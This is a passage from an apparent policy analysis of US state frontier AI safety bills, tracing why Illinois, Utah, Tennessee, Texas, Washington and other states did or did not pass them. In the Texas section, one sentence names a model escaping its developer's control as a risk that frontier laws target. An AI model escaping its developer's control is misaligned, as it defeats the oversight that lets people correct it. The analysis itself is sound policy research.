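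In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published after Pritzker signed the bill, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) listed independent audits, which Illinois had added, among the essential elements of a common standard. He also warned other states against "policy creep" and said they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

Lehane, a lobbyist and former Democratic strategist, also pointed to party. He said that California, New York and Illinois were always going to regulate because they are "deep blue states that tend to be more regulatory-oriented", and that the only question was how. He also said Newsom and Hochul had worried that an overly strict law would lose their states a share of the AI economy. Lehane has an interest in presenting his employer's concessions as realism, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that one company had shaped the governor's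 decisions. Still, his account combines the two explanations, with party leading these states to regulate and industry limiting how far their laws go.

### Chicago and the state's record on technology

Illinois has its own technology industry, but that industry does not seem to explain SB 315. Chicago has many software and financial technology companies and a large Google office. If these businesses had produced the bill, some of them should appear in its history. The companies that negotiated it were from San Francisco, and the trade groups that criticised it represent members across the country. The most visible local business group was the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed Didech's first bill. Neither Didech nor Edly-Allen has described anything like Wiener's dinners with lab researchers. Edly-Allen justified the bill by comparing AI with social media, which she thought legislators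 had left alone for too long.

Illinois's own record of regulating technology is a more plausible rival explanation. In 2008 the state passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and lets individuals sue those that don't. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one such case. So Illinois legislators had long experience of a state law that changed how Californian companies behaved. They had also regulated AI in job interviews in 2019 and banned AI therapy in 2025.

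This record probably made Illinois quicker to act and led the companies to take the state seriously. It explains less about the content of SB 315, which only the attorney general can enforce, whereas the biometric law got its force from private lawsuits. It also doesn't explain why HB 3506 failed in 2025, when the record was almost the same. Texas and Washington State also have biometric privacy laws, but neither has a frontier law.

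### Connecticut

Connecticut had a determined sponsor and a Democratic trifecta but produced much less. Senator James Maroney, who wrote the state's data privacy law, spent three years on AI legislation. His earlier bills followed Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The 2024 version nearly passed, but Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened to veto it because he feared it would hold back innovation. A second attempt failed in 2025.

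SB 5, which Lamont signed in May 2026, was the compromise. "It is a start, it's not an end point," Maroney said. The law covers chatbots, automated decisions in employment and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Its frontier provisions go little further than an anonymous channel for employees' warnings. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line in Illinois, Connecticut and New York* (Duball and White, 2026) reports that a large developer must also give its leadership regular internal updates on how it is handling the dangers that employees report.

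Most of the three-year fight was about discrimination and automated decisions, so it is weak evidence of how Connecticut's Democrats would treat a full frontier bill. Lamont's veto threat is more informative because he worried about innovation, much as Newsom did over SB 1047, even though he had no frontier lab to lose. Governors can evidently feel pressure to attract AI companies even in states without frontier labs.

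### Massachusetts, Virginia and Vermont

Massachusetts has come closest to becoming a fourth state with a full frontier law. S 2630, the bill that copied California's text, has not become law on its own, but the Senate attached AI rules to the economic development package that the two chambers are still negotiating. If they do not agree before the two-year session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

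Republicans did not cause the delay, since Democrats hold the governorship and more than four fifths of the seats in each chamber. The senators' later additions to S 2630 may have contributed. CSIS groups the bill with the Illinois and Michigan bills as part of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, but the additions went further, and OpenAI objected even though it had endorsed a yearly audit in Illinois. A bill that goes beyond the common template loses the lab support that SB 315 had.

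In Virginia, a change of party control removed one obstacle to a frontier AI law but did not produce one in its first year. In 2025 the state's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on high-risk AI. Democrats gained a trifecta in January 2026, and legislators considered two limited frontier bills, HB 713 and SB 365, but neither became law. They did enact HB 797, which directs a state commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026).

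Vermont's H 341 did not become law in the 2025–26 session either. Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, had vetoed a data privacy bill in 2024, and the prospect of another veto may have discouraged legislators. But the bill was still pending a year after its introduction, so the Democratic legislature had not made it a priority.

### Party, labs and the order of events

Illinois has a full frontier law and no frontier lab, so a state does not need a home lab to enact one. Illinois is much stronger evidence of this than New York, where the presence of investors, newsrooms and company offices could still help explain the law.

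Party explains the pattern in these states better than local industry does, but Democratic control alone is not enough. All three states with full frontier laws are Democratic, but of the 15 states besides California where Democrats had trifectas in 2026, only New York and Illinois have such laws. Massachusetts is still negotiating, and Connecticut has only a whistleblower rule. The Illinois votes also fit poorly with the idea that Democrats pass these bills over Republican resistance.

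The change within Illinois is more informative than any comparison between states, because Democrats ran the government in both 2025 and 2026 and no frontier lab moved its headquarters to Chicago in between. Didech's bill died after a 7 to 4 committee vote, while Edly-Allen's passed the House without opposition a year later. By then California and New York had enacted laws that Illinois could build on, and the two best-known labs wanted a third state to match those laws. The danger was also easier to see. Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was too powerful to release to the public, and a witness from Secure AI Project told senators that three leading developers had found their models might help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can say how much each of these developments contributed.

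The Californian labs may still have mattered to how frontier bills began. HB 3506 came a year after SB 1047 and used its central mechanism, a published safety protocol with outside audits. Without the researchers who talked to Wiener in 2023, Didech might have had nothing to adapt, and without the legislative fights in California and New York, the companies might not have been ready to settle in Illinois. Showing that labs did not matter at the start would require a state without them to have acted before California, and none did.

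## Frontier bills in states where Republicans hold power

Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee have neither Democratic governments nor frontier lab headquarters, so the party and industry explanations both predict that nobody there will file a frontier bill. Yet Republicans filed one in each state in January 2026, and another Republican, Sarah Lightner, had filed one in 2025 in Michigan, where the parties share power. Both explanations were therefore wrong about where bills would be introduced, although they correctly predicted that none of the four would become law. The bills may have failed because Republican legislators didn't want such laws, or because national leaders stopped them from passing laws they did want.

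| 2026 bill | Republican sponsors | Furthest point | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Doug Fiefia; Michael McKell in the Senate | House floor, 5 February | Died in the House, 6 March |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Tanya Storer | Awaiting first floor debate, 24 March | Indefinitely postponed, 17 April |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Jason Zachary; Ken Yager in the Senate | Passed the House 94 to 0, 16 April | Died in the Senate, 24 April |

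### How the idea reached Republican legislators

Fiefia learned about AI while working in the industry. According to *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, an Associated Press profile (Riccardi, 2026), he grew up in Utah, moved to Silicon Valley to work in sales for Google, and rose to manage a team that helped other companies use an early Google AI model. The experience convinced him that the big technology companies cared mainly about money. His case suggests a weaker version of the industry explanation, in which a legislator needs some contact with the industry but can apply what he learned there in a state with no labs.

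Fiefia also knew other legislators working on the same problem. He and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead an AI task force at Future Caucus, a network of younger state lawmakers. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, is a member. Priestley told Riccardi that the group shares bill ideas and compares notes on lobbyists over video calls and in group chats. A Utah Republican could get a proposal from a Manhattan Democrat this way even without Encode and Secure AI Project, the advocacy groups that lobbied in all three states.

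Fiefia's text certainly came from other states. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version of HB 286 that reached the House floor, follows California's definition of catastrophic risk almost clause by clause, including its three exclusions. Utah's definition is slightly broader because it covers any help with making a weapon of mass destruction, not just expert-level help. The bill's maximum fines match New York's.

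Republican sponsors filed bills about as strict as those filed by Democrats. HB 286 had much the same requirements for a published plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection as California's SB 53. Lightner's HB 4668 went further and would have required an outside audit, while California's legislators were removing their own audit requirement. Party may still have affected what happened to the bills after they were filed.

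### Child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill

The three bills of 2026 added child safety provisions, which the California and New York laws lack. HB 286 defined a "covered risk" as either a catastrophic risk or a child safety risk, and would have required a separate published plan for each. The child protection plan would have been required of large frontier developers that ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users, if minors were likely to use it. It would have had to address the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Developers would have had to report both catastrophic and child safety incidents to the same state office within 15 days.

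Fiefia said the death of Adam Raine inspired the bill, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Raine was a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his family is suing OpenAI. On the House floor, Fiefia said the company rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and did not follow its own safety protocols, as UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports. If he was right, the two halves of the bill belong together, because a developer that ignores its own rules to beat a competitor could harm one teenager or many thousands of people. Requiring developers to publish their rules and follow them would address both dangers.

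Child safety also brought in supporters who had no history with AI risk. According to a Nebraska Legislature committee statement, the Nebraska Catholic Conference, the Nebraska Family Alliance and Mothers Against Media Addiction testified for LB 1083 on 9 February, as did Secure AI Project and the state attorney general's office. Nobody testified against it.

The focus on child safety also had a legal motive. Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety, and Andrew Doris of Secure AI Project told a Tennessee advisory council that HB 1898 fell within the administration's exceptions, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). This gives some support to R Street's complaint that legislators use child safety to get around the order, although Doris made the argument openly and also relied on the bill's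 focus on transparency.

A weakness of the pairing was that a legislator who cared only about children could vote for a simpler bill if there was one. In Nebraska, the same committee heard such a bill on the same day, LB 1185, which dealt only with chatbots. A Google representative testified in favour, and the committee advanced it 8 to 0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026).

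### Pressure from Washington

State Republicans had already helped defeat the national party's first attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025, Republicans in the US House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Republican Governors Association published a letter from Republican governors asking Congress to remove it. Republican leaders in Utah's House joined a similar letter, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July.

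That vote shows how strongly Republicans would defend the states' power to pass AI laws, but it does not show that they wanted frontier laws. The governors' examples of good regulation were rules on copyright, sexual images and telling people when they are talking to a machine.

After the moratorium failed, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order threatened states with lawsuits and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws, but it could not override them itself. It concerned laws that states had enacted, not bills still in progress, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* points out. Utah's legislators could lawfully have ignored the order when they considered HB 286.

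Some Utah leaders thought Trump's preemption of state AI regulations was not aimed at Utah. Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, said Trump was "looking more at California, Colorado, New York" (Cabrera, 2025, *What Utah leaders say about Trump's preemption on AI state regulations*). Those states regulated the models themselves, which Cullimore thought could stifle innovation. He wanted Utah to regulate how businesses use AI with consumers. He said this two months before the White House wrote to him about Fiefia's bill, which regulated the models.

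### How HB 286 died

A Utah House committee endorsed the bill 8 to 0 on 27 January, with two members not voting (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). Nine days later, on the House floor, the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which means setting it aside without a vote. Circling can be a routine delay while the sponsor makes changes or looks for support, but the House never returned to this bill.

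The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, came a week after the bill was circled. It says the administration is "categorically opposed" to the bill and considers it "unfixable", and gives no reason beyond a conflict with the administration's AI agenda. McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked.

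The legislative history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), from a bill-tracking service, shows that the bill never left the House, which sent it back to the Rules Committee on 3 March and formally disposed of it on 6 March, the last day of the session. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) mistakenly reports that it died in the Senate, possibly because the White House addressed its memo to Cullimore in the Senate and the Senate voted down a different AI bill by Fiefia.

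The order of events matters more than the chamber, because UPR puts the memo a few days before the circling, which would make the White House the obvious cause. The memo actually came after the circling, so it can explain only why the bill stayed circled. The White House could still have influenced the circling itself. Axios' *Scoop*, the mid-February article that revealed the memo, cites a source who said officials had spent the past two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would satisfy them. Those conversations may have begun before 5 February, and Snider may have known about them.

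### Tennessee and Nebraska

Tennessee's HB 1898 advanced further than any other frontier bill in a Republican-controlled state. House deputy speaker Zachary sponsored it, and 15 of its 16 sponsors were Republicans. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records unanimous votes in a subcommittee and two committees before the House passed the bill 94 to 0 on 16 April. But the Senate had sent its own version back to the Commerce and Labor Committee a day earlier. That version was dead by 24 April, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (2026).

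The White House treated this bill differently. Doris said that the White House had reviewed the text and that legislators had worked its feedback into the Senate version. StateScoop could not establish which amendments came from the White House, but together the amendments made the bill much narrower. They tightened the definition of catastrophic risk, replaced full disclosures with public summaries, and excluded customer service and video game chatbots.

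It is unclear how much of the frontier bill remained by the end. Three days before the House vote, the free-market Council for Citizens Against Government Waste (CCAGW, 2026) was still objecting to duties on catastrophic risk. But Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child-safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Senate committee meeting, describes a bill about large consumer chatbots. The *Research Plan* (2026) of TACIR, a state research commission, later counted the bill among the year's chatbot bills and did not mention catastrophe. The 94 votes are good evidence that Tennessee Republicans will regulate the largest AI companies to protect children, but weaker evidence that they support a full frontier law.

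xAI, which trains its models in data centres around Memphis, is one possible source of local industry influence in Tennessee. SB 2171 would probably have covered the company. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026) warned the Senate committee that the bill could push innovation and investment out of the state.

Little else supports a local industry effect. The House passed the bill with no votes against it despite the data centres. StateScoop links the narrowing to the White House and does not mention xAI. The data centres also do not explain why anyone filed the bill. Yager and Zachary represent Kingston and Knoxville, at the other end of the state from Memphis, and a data centre mostly employs people who keep the machines running, rather than researchers like those who talked to Scott Wiener in San Francisco. xAI may have lobbied senators privately, but the known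 opposition came from national groups, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Its state policy manager, Mann (2026), in *HB 1898*, told legislators that the association shared their concern for children but that the bill was poorly tailored.

Nebraska's bill may have run out of time. Storer made LB 1083 her priority bill, which improved its chances of debate, and it was ready for the floor by 24 March. The legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Nebraska usually disposes of unfinished bills this way at the end of a two-year legislature, so the postponement doesn't mean senators rejected it. Storer and eight colleagues then proposed a study of AI risks to public safety before the next session.

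Michigan's HB 4668 had not become law by early December, but that cannot be attributed to one party, because a bill there needs Republican votes in the House and Democratic votes in the Senate. The bill is useful as evidence mainly because a Republican filed it before any state had enacted a frontier law, and without a child safety section to make it more attractive.

### Republican ideology or national leaders

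Frontier bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee passed every recorded vote they received, then stopped moving. If Republican legislators had objected to these bills on principle, some should have voted no in committee, as four members did when Democrats proposed one in Illinois in 2025. This suggests that leaders who control the agenda stopped the bills. The evidence is not conclusive, because a yes vote in committee carries little political risk and legislators often let leaders kill a bill to avoid opposing it publicly.

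Several Utahns blamed the White House. Fiefia told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the intervention was why the bill never got a vote. Melissa McKay, of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, told Axios that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it." Both supported the bill and had reason to blame the White House rather than a lack of support among their own legislators. But the House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns, which at least suggests they carried weight with him. Riccardi reports that the administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri.

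On 3 March, 51 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump not to block state AI laws. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a Washington advocacy group, defended bills aimed at "mitigating risks at leading AI labs" as well as those protecting children, and called state action consistent with conservative principles. The group also organised the letter, according to MLex's *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026). The signers made up only a little over 1% of Republican state legislators. Thirteen came from Ohio and two from Utah, neither of them a sponsor of HB 286. The letter shows that some Republicans wanted frontier rules and would tell the president so, but not that a majority in any chamber agreed.

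Some opposition in Utah was also independent of the memo, or at least came before it. Cullimore had criticised regulating models in December. Daniel McCay, a Republican state senator, was glad the bill had died. He told Riccardi that it went beyond child safety into whistleblower protection and risk disclosure, and that it "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business." Republicans would be expected to raise these objections if the party explanation is right.

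Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, is the best clue to what the Senate would have done with HB 286. It regulated companion chatbots and had no frontier provisions. The House passed it by 68 to 1 on 20 February, eight days after the memo, so House Republicans were still passing AI bills. According to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026), it failed in the Senate on 5 March by 12 votes to 15, even though Cullimore, the majority leader, sponsored it there. The Senate might well have rejected HB 286 too, even without intervention from Washington.

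On balance, the events in Utah suggest that national pressure, more than ideology, kept HB 286 from getting a vote in the House. A committee had approved the bill without dissent, the White House worked against it for weeks, and the speaker showed sympathy for the White House's position. These events do not prove that the bill had a majority in the House, that Snider circled it because of the White House, or that the Senate would have passed it. The two explanations also overlap, since a one-sentence memo is more likely to persuade legislators who already have doubts.

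Fiefia defied the president and still won his Republican primary. On 23 June he beat McCay for a Senate seat by 69.5% to 30.5%. He had made AI a centrepiece of his campaign, though voters may have had other reasons to replace McCay. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, has also moved towards regulating frontier AI. In September he called on Congress to require incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent evaluations of the most advanced models, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. HB 286 contained versions of all three, including a duty on large developers to explain how they used outside evaluators, but Cox wanted the rules to come from Congress.

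Fiefia will enter the Senate in January 2027. After HB 286 died, he said he would work with industry between sessions to refine it, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. At the end of November, however, Broadband Breakfast still treated a new frontier bill as an open question. Congress may limit what he can file. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but would spare rules that protect minors. A summary from one of its sponsors suggests that more protective state laws could survive. If the stricter reading prevails, Utah could still enact the child protection half of HB 286, but not the half it took from California.

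## Texas and Washington State, which have the industry but no frontier law

Texas and Washington State both have large technology industries, but neither has a frontier law. The party explanation fits Texas, which Republicans governed when California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Washington State has a Democratic trifecta and is home to Microsoft and Amazon, so under either the party or the local industry explanation, it should have followed California.

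Texas passed a general AI law in 2025, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA). Its first version placed extensive duties on private companies, but its sponsor dropped most of them within three months. Supporters of either the party or the local industry explanation could cite that change as evidence.

### TRAIGA's two versions

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Southlake, near Fort Worth, chaired the Texas legislature's technology caucus. He belonged to a multistate group of legislators, led by James Maroney of Connecticut, who were writing bills like Colorado's against discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. In autumn 2024, he emailed a 41-page draft bill to interested parties, according to GovTech's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. He filed it as HB 1709 on 23 December, according to *Texas Responsible AI Governance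 Act* in the AI policy database AGORA. He said he wanted "a red state model" that other Republicans could adopt.

On 14 March 2025, the last day for filing bills that session, Capriglione introduced a replacement, HB 149, under the same name. The table compares the duties in HB 1709 with those in the final law. It draws on MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) and *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025), and on *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (2025) by two lawyers, Ferraro and Saber.

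| Subject | HB 1709, December 2024 | HB 149 as signed, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems must take reasonable care to prevent it | Companies may not build or use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully; unequal results alone do not prove intent |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, for high-risk systems | None |
| Risk management | Companies must follow certain standards | Voluntary, but following a recognised framework is a defence |
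| Telling people they are dealing with AI | All developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or characteristics) | Banned for everyone | Banned for government |
| Identifying individuals from biometric data | Banned for everyone | Banned for government without consent |
| State AI council | Could make rules | Advisory |

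The signed law still applies to nearly any company that does business in Texas. It bans AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, and systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes. But a company that causes one of these harms by accident has not broken the law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before he can act. Penalties reach $12,000 for a correctable violation and $200,000 for an uncorrectable one.

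Few legislators objected to the narrower bill, HB 149. The House passed it 146 to 3 on 23 April, according to TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025). A Senate committee approved it 11 to 0, the full Senate passed it 31 to 0, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June. These votes are a poor guide to support for HB 1709, because Capriglione abandoned that bill before either chamber voted on it.

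### Why the bill shrank

Possible explanations for the retreat are the November 2024 election, President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI, and a campaign against the bill by companies and free-market groups.

The election is the easiest to rule out as a direct cause. Capriglione's draft of the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* was already circulating by 1 November, four days before the vote. Seven weeks after the vote, he filed a bill built on the same high-risk framework. In a press release quoted in Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*, he said that Texas was "taking a proactive approach". Republicans controlled the state before and after the election, so any effect must have come through what Trump did once in office.

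Trump's order fits the dates better. In January 2025 he repealed President Biden's order on AI and replaced it with a policy of removing barriers to innovation. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason argued against the original Texas bill by citing that change and a Paris speech in which Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. According to Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*, the bill's critics gained ground because of the administration's approach. But the order concerned federal policy and placed no limits on state legislatures, and in February Capriglione was still defending his first bill, telling Pluribus News that "there are valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability".

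Companies and free-market groups began opposing the bill before the order, and people close to the bill mentioned this opposition as a cause of the rewrite. Fortune (2025) reported that by 8 January critics were calling HB 1709 part of a "patchwork of state mandates" that would harm national AI policy. MultiState attributes the rewrite to industry complaints that the requirements were vague and too broad. When Capriglione introduced HB 149, the technology caucus's executive director said that it better reflected what "stakeholders" had told them over the past few months. In June, Capriglione told IAPP that he had not wanted to be "overburdensome" and that "we were listening to industry".

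The sponsor's bill had just succeeded, so he had reason to describe his concessions as good listening, and he might not have wanted to credit the White House. Even so, his account fits the sequence of events. The campaign against the bill probably caused the rewrite, and Trump's order probably made the campaign harder to resist.

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws may have affected the bill's final stages, but it cannot explain the main retreat. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested to IAPP that legislators might have narrowed TRAIGA to persuade Congress not to impose the moratorium. But the proposal came two months after Capriglione filed HB 149, and he said most of the work was finished by then. He also opposed the moratorium, partly because he thought its wording was so unclear that it could stop towns from approving data centres. Abbott did have the proposal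 in mind when he signed the bill, and in a message published by the Office of the Texas Governor he gave uncertainty about future federal law as his reason.

### Industry pressure or Republican ideology

Opponents of HB 1709 made both business and ideological arguments, so the campaign against it does not show whether industry or ideology mattered more. Companies objected to the cost and vagueness of the duties. Free-market groups appealed to Republicans' party identity by calling the bill a "blue-state model that hampers innovation". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had criticised the first version, praised the second as consistent with "Texas values" and with the Trump administration's approach.

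One provision of HB 149, as filed in March, does point to ideology. It would have barred AI systems from intentionally discriminating against political viewpoints, for example by blocking or demonetising someone's speech. Conservatives had long accused social media companies of doing this, and the industry had fought a similar Texas law up to the Supreme Court. The filed bill also dropped HB 1709's broad exemption for small businesses. A bill written only to satisfy companies would have kept the exemption and left out the viewpoint rule. Republicans were willing to place a new restriction on private companies when it served a conservative cause, much as they later did with chatbots and children. The signed law has no separate rule on viewpoints, only a ban on AI systems whose sole purpose is to impair constitutional rights.

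Texas conservatives also disagreed about the result. After the House vote, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, an influential conservative think tank in Austin, called the bill "pro-innovation and pro-humanity" in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149*. Texas Policy Research, another free-market group in the state, was still criticising the law in 2026, in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*.

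Other states' experience with the same kind of bill favours the industry explanation. HB 1709 was one of more than a dozen related bills on high-risk AI, most of which met similar resistance. Governor Lamont, a Democrat, had helped stop Maroney's own bills in Connecticut, and in May 2025 Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked legislators to delay the law there, as Ferraro and Saber report. Because Democrats also backed away from broad duties on companies, the retreat in Texas did not require Republican ideology, although that ideology may have made it quicker and more complete.

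### Why Texas is a weak test

TRAIGA was never a frontier bill, so its history is only indirect evidence about such bills. HB 1709 dealt mainly with discrimination, and Fortune contrasted it with SB 1047 for that reason. The final law regulates what people do with AI, however powerful the model is. It also requires intent, which would make it nearly useless against the dangers that frontier bills address. If a model helped a stranger make a biological weapon or escaped the developer's control, the developer would almost certainly not have intended it.

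TRAIGA comes closest to a frontier law in giving the attorney general power to demand information. After a single consumer complaint, he can require a developer to describe a system's purpose, training data, known limitations and safeguards, and to provide the metrics it uses to evaluate performance. Unlike California, Texas requires a developer to explain its system only if someone complains and the attorney general decides to investigate, and the act does not make the answers public.

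Even a clear defeat for a frontier bill in Texas would have been hard to interpret, because the companies and the governing party there wanted much the same thing. The party explanation predicts that Republicans would reject the bill, and the industry explanation predicts that a state with so many technology companies and data centres would protect them. In California, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 made it somewhat easier to tell the two pressures apart.

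The legislative calendar is another reason for caution. Texas legislators meet in regular session only in odd-numbered years, from January until about the start of June. The governor can call special sessions but chooses their subjects. The 2023 session ended more than three months before Scott Wiener published his outline in California, and Texas had no regular session in 2026, when legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois took up their bills. Texans have therefore had one regular session, in 2025, to copy a frontier bill. When bill filing closed that March, no state had enacted a frontier law.

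No Texas legislator is known to have filed a frontier bill in 2025. Legislators did introduce nearly two dozen other AI bills in the week of the filing deadline alone, and by June they had sent Abbott about a dozen, according to MultiState. These dealt with sexual deepfakes, health care, financial fraud and the government's own use of AI. Capriglione, the legislator best placed to write a frontier bill, had learned about AI policy from Maroney's group, which concentrated on discrimination. Diffusion may therefore help explain what Texas did, because Capriglione copied the model he knew rather than Wiener's.

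### SpaceX, data centres and the 2027 session

Texas gained a frontier lab when SpaceX took over xAI, eight months after Abbott signed TRAIGA, and the legislature has not held a regular session since. The company's headquarters therefore cannot explain why TRAIGA was narrowed or why Texas had no frontier bill in 2025. Texas is not yet an example of a state where a local lab has kept such a bill from passing.

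The Texas headquarters could matter in 2027. By CSIS's count, xAI has models above California's computing threshold, so a similar frontier law in Texas would cover a company based in the state. Legislators would have to consider the jobs and investment that SpaceX brings, and the company could threaten to expand elsewhere. But its owner, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047, so his position is hard to predict. The takeover also did not create a community of worried researchers near Austin like the one around Wiener.

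The rest of the state's AI industry is large but not unusually concentrated, since Texas's share of US AI job postings is close to its share of the population, about 9%. The industry's most visible political problem is its use of land and electricity. In August 2026, a Texas House committee heard nine hours of testimony about data centres and the high-voltage lines planned for the state (Cobler, Nogueras Ramos and Foxhall 2026, *Texans, legislators debate transmission lines at hearing*). Residents who object to a power line may have no opinion on catastrophic risk, but a public dispute with AI companies makes it politically easier for legislators to regulate them. It also weakens the assumption that a state with many data centres will always protect the industry.

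The November 2026 elections changed party control in Texas, one of the two factors in this comparison. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative, defeated Abbott with 56% of the vote (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). Democrats also won every other statewide race, including lieutenant governor and attorney general (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*). They will control the House from January, but Republicans kept the Senate (Cobler, 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*).

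Texas will thus have divided government, which makes 2027 a better test than 2025 was. If party is decisive, House Democrats would probably file and pass a frontier bill, and Senate Republicans would block it. If local industry is decisive, Democrats would probably hesitate too, because they would now be answerable for the state's economy. Ken Paxton, the departing Republican attorney general, used consumer protection and privacy law aggressively against AI companies, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). His Democratic successor will also inherit TRAIGA's investigative powers.

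Texas legislators filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the day filing opened for the new session (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). None is known to be a frontier AI bill, but members can keep filing until March.

### Washington State's AI bills

Washington State legislators have worked on AI for several years without producing a known frontier bill. In 2024 they created an AI task force in the attorney general's office, with members from industry, labour and civil liberties groups. Bob Ferguson, then the Democratic attorney general and now governor, had proposed it. The Senate's final vote was 30 to 19, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

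WA AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) came out in December, a month before the next session. It recommended that the state adopt the ethical principles of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, that developers disclose where their training data came from, and that companies with high-risk systems adopt rules for governing them. It defined high-risk systems as those that could significantly affect people's lives, health, safety or rights. That could cover some dangerous models, but the definition is based on how a system affects individuals and does not single out the most capable models.

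The main bills of 2026 followed a similar agenda.

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 6120 | High-risk AI and discrimination | Died in committee |
| HB 2157 | High-risk AI and discrimination | Not law |
| SB 6284, with HB 2667 as its House counterpart | Consumer protection and discrimination | Died in the Senate's budget committee |
| HB 1170 | Making AI-generated content traceable | Law, March 2026 |
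| HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | Law, March 2026 |

SB 6284 was the broadest of the failed bills that advanced. Six Democrats and three Republicans sponsored it, and the Senate's environment, energy and technology committee approved a revised version on 3 February, according to LegiScan's *WA SB6284* (2026). The budget committee, Ways and Means, held a hearing three days later but took no further action. BillTrack50's *SB6284* (2026) describes it as a bill against discriminatory treatment by AI systems, so even if it had passed, Washington would not have had a frontier law.

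The two bills that passed place real duties on AI companies. HB 1170 requires some developers to add watermarks or hidden data so that people can trace content that AI has created or substantially changed. Ferguson had asked legislators for the bill (Nickelsburg, 2026, *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*). The House passed it 56 to 37 (Washington Senate, 2026, *Senate Bill Report*). Democrats held 59 of the 98 House seats, so the vote probably split nearly along party lines. HB 2225 lets individuals sue companies that break its rules on chatbots, which businesses usually resist strongly. In *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*, Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) warned companies that some of the bill's key terms were undefined.

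The party explanation is therefore only partly right about Washington State. Its Democrats regulate AI companies, apparently over Republican objections, but they have not regulated catastrophic risk.

### Why Washington State has no frontier bill

Nobody appears to have filed a frontier bill in Washington State, so there was no bill for companies to defeat or a budget committee to reject. An explanation has to show why no legislator sponsored one, and the failure of SB 6284 is useful only as a sign of what a sponsor might have expected.

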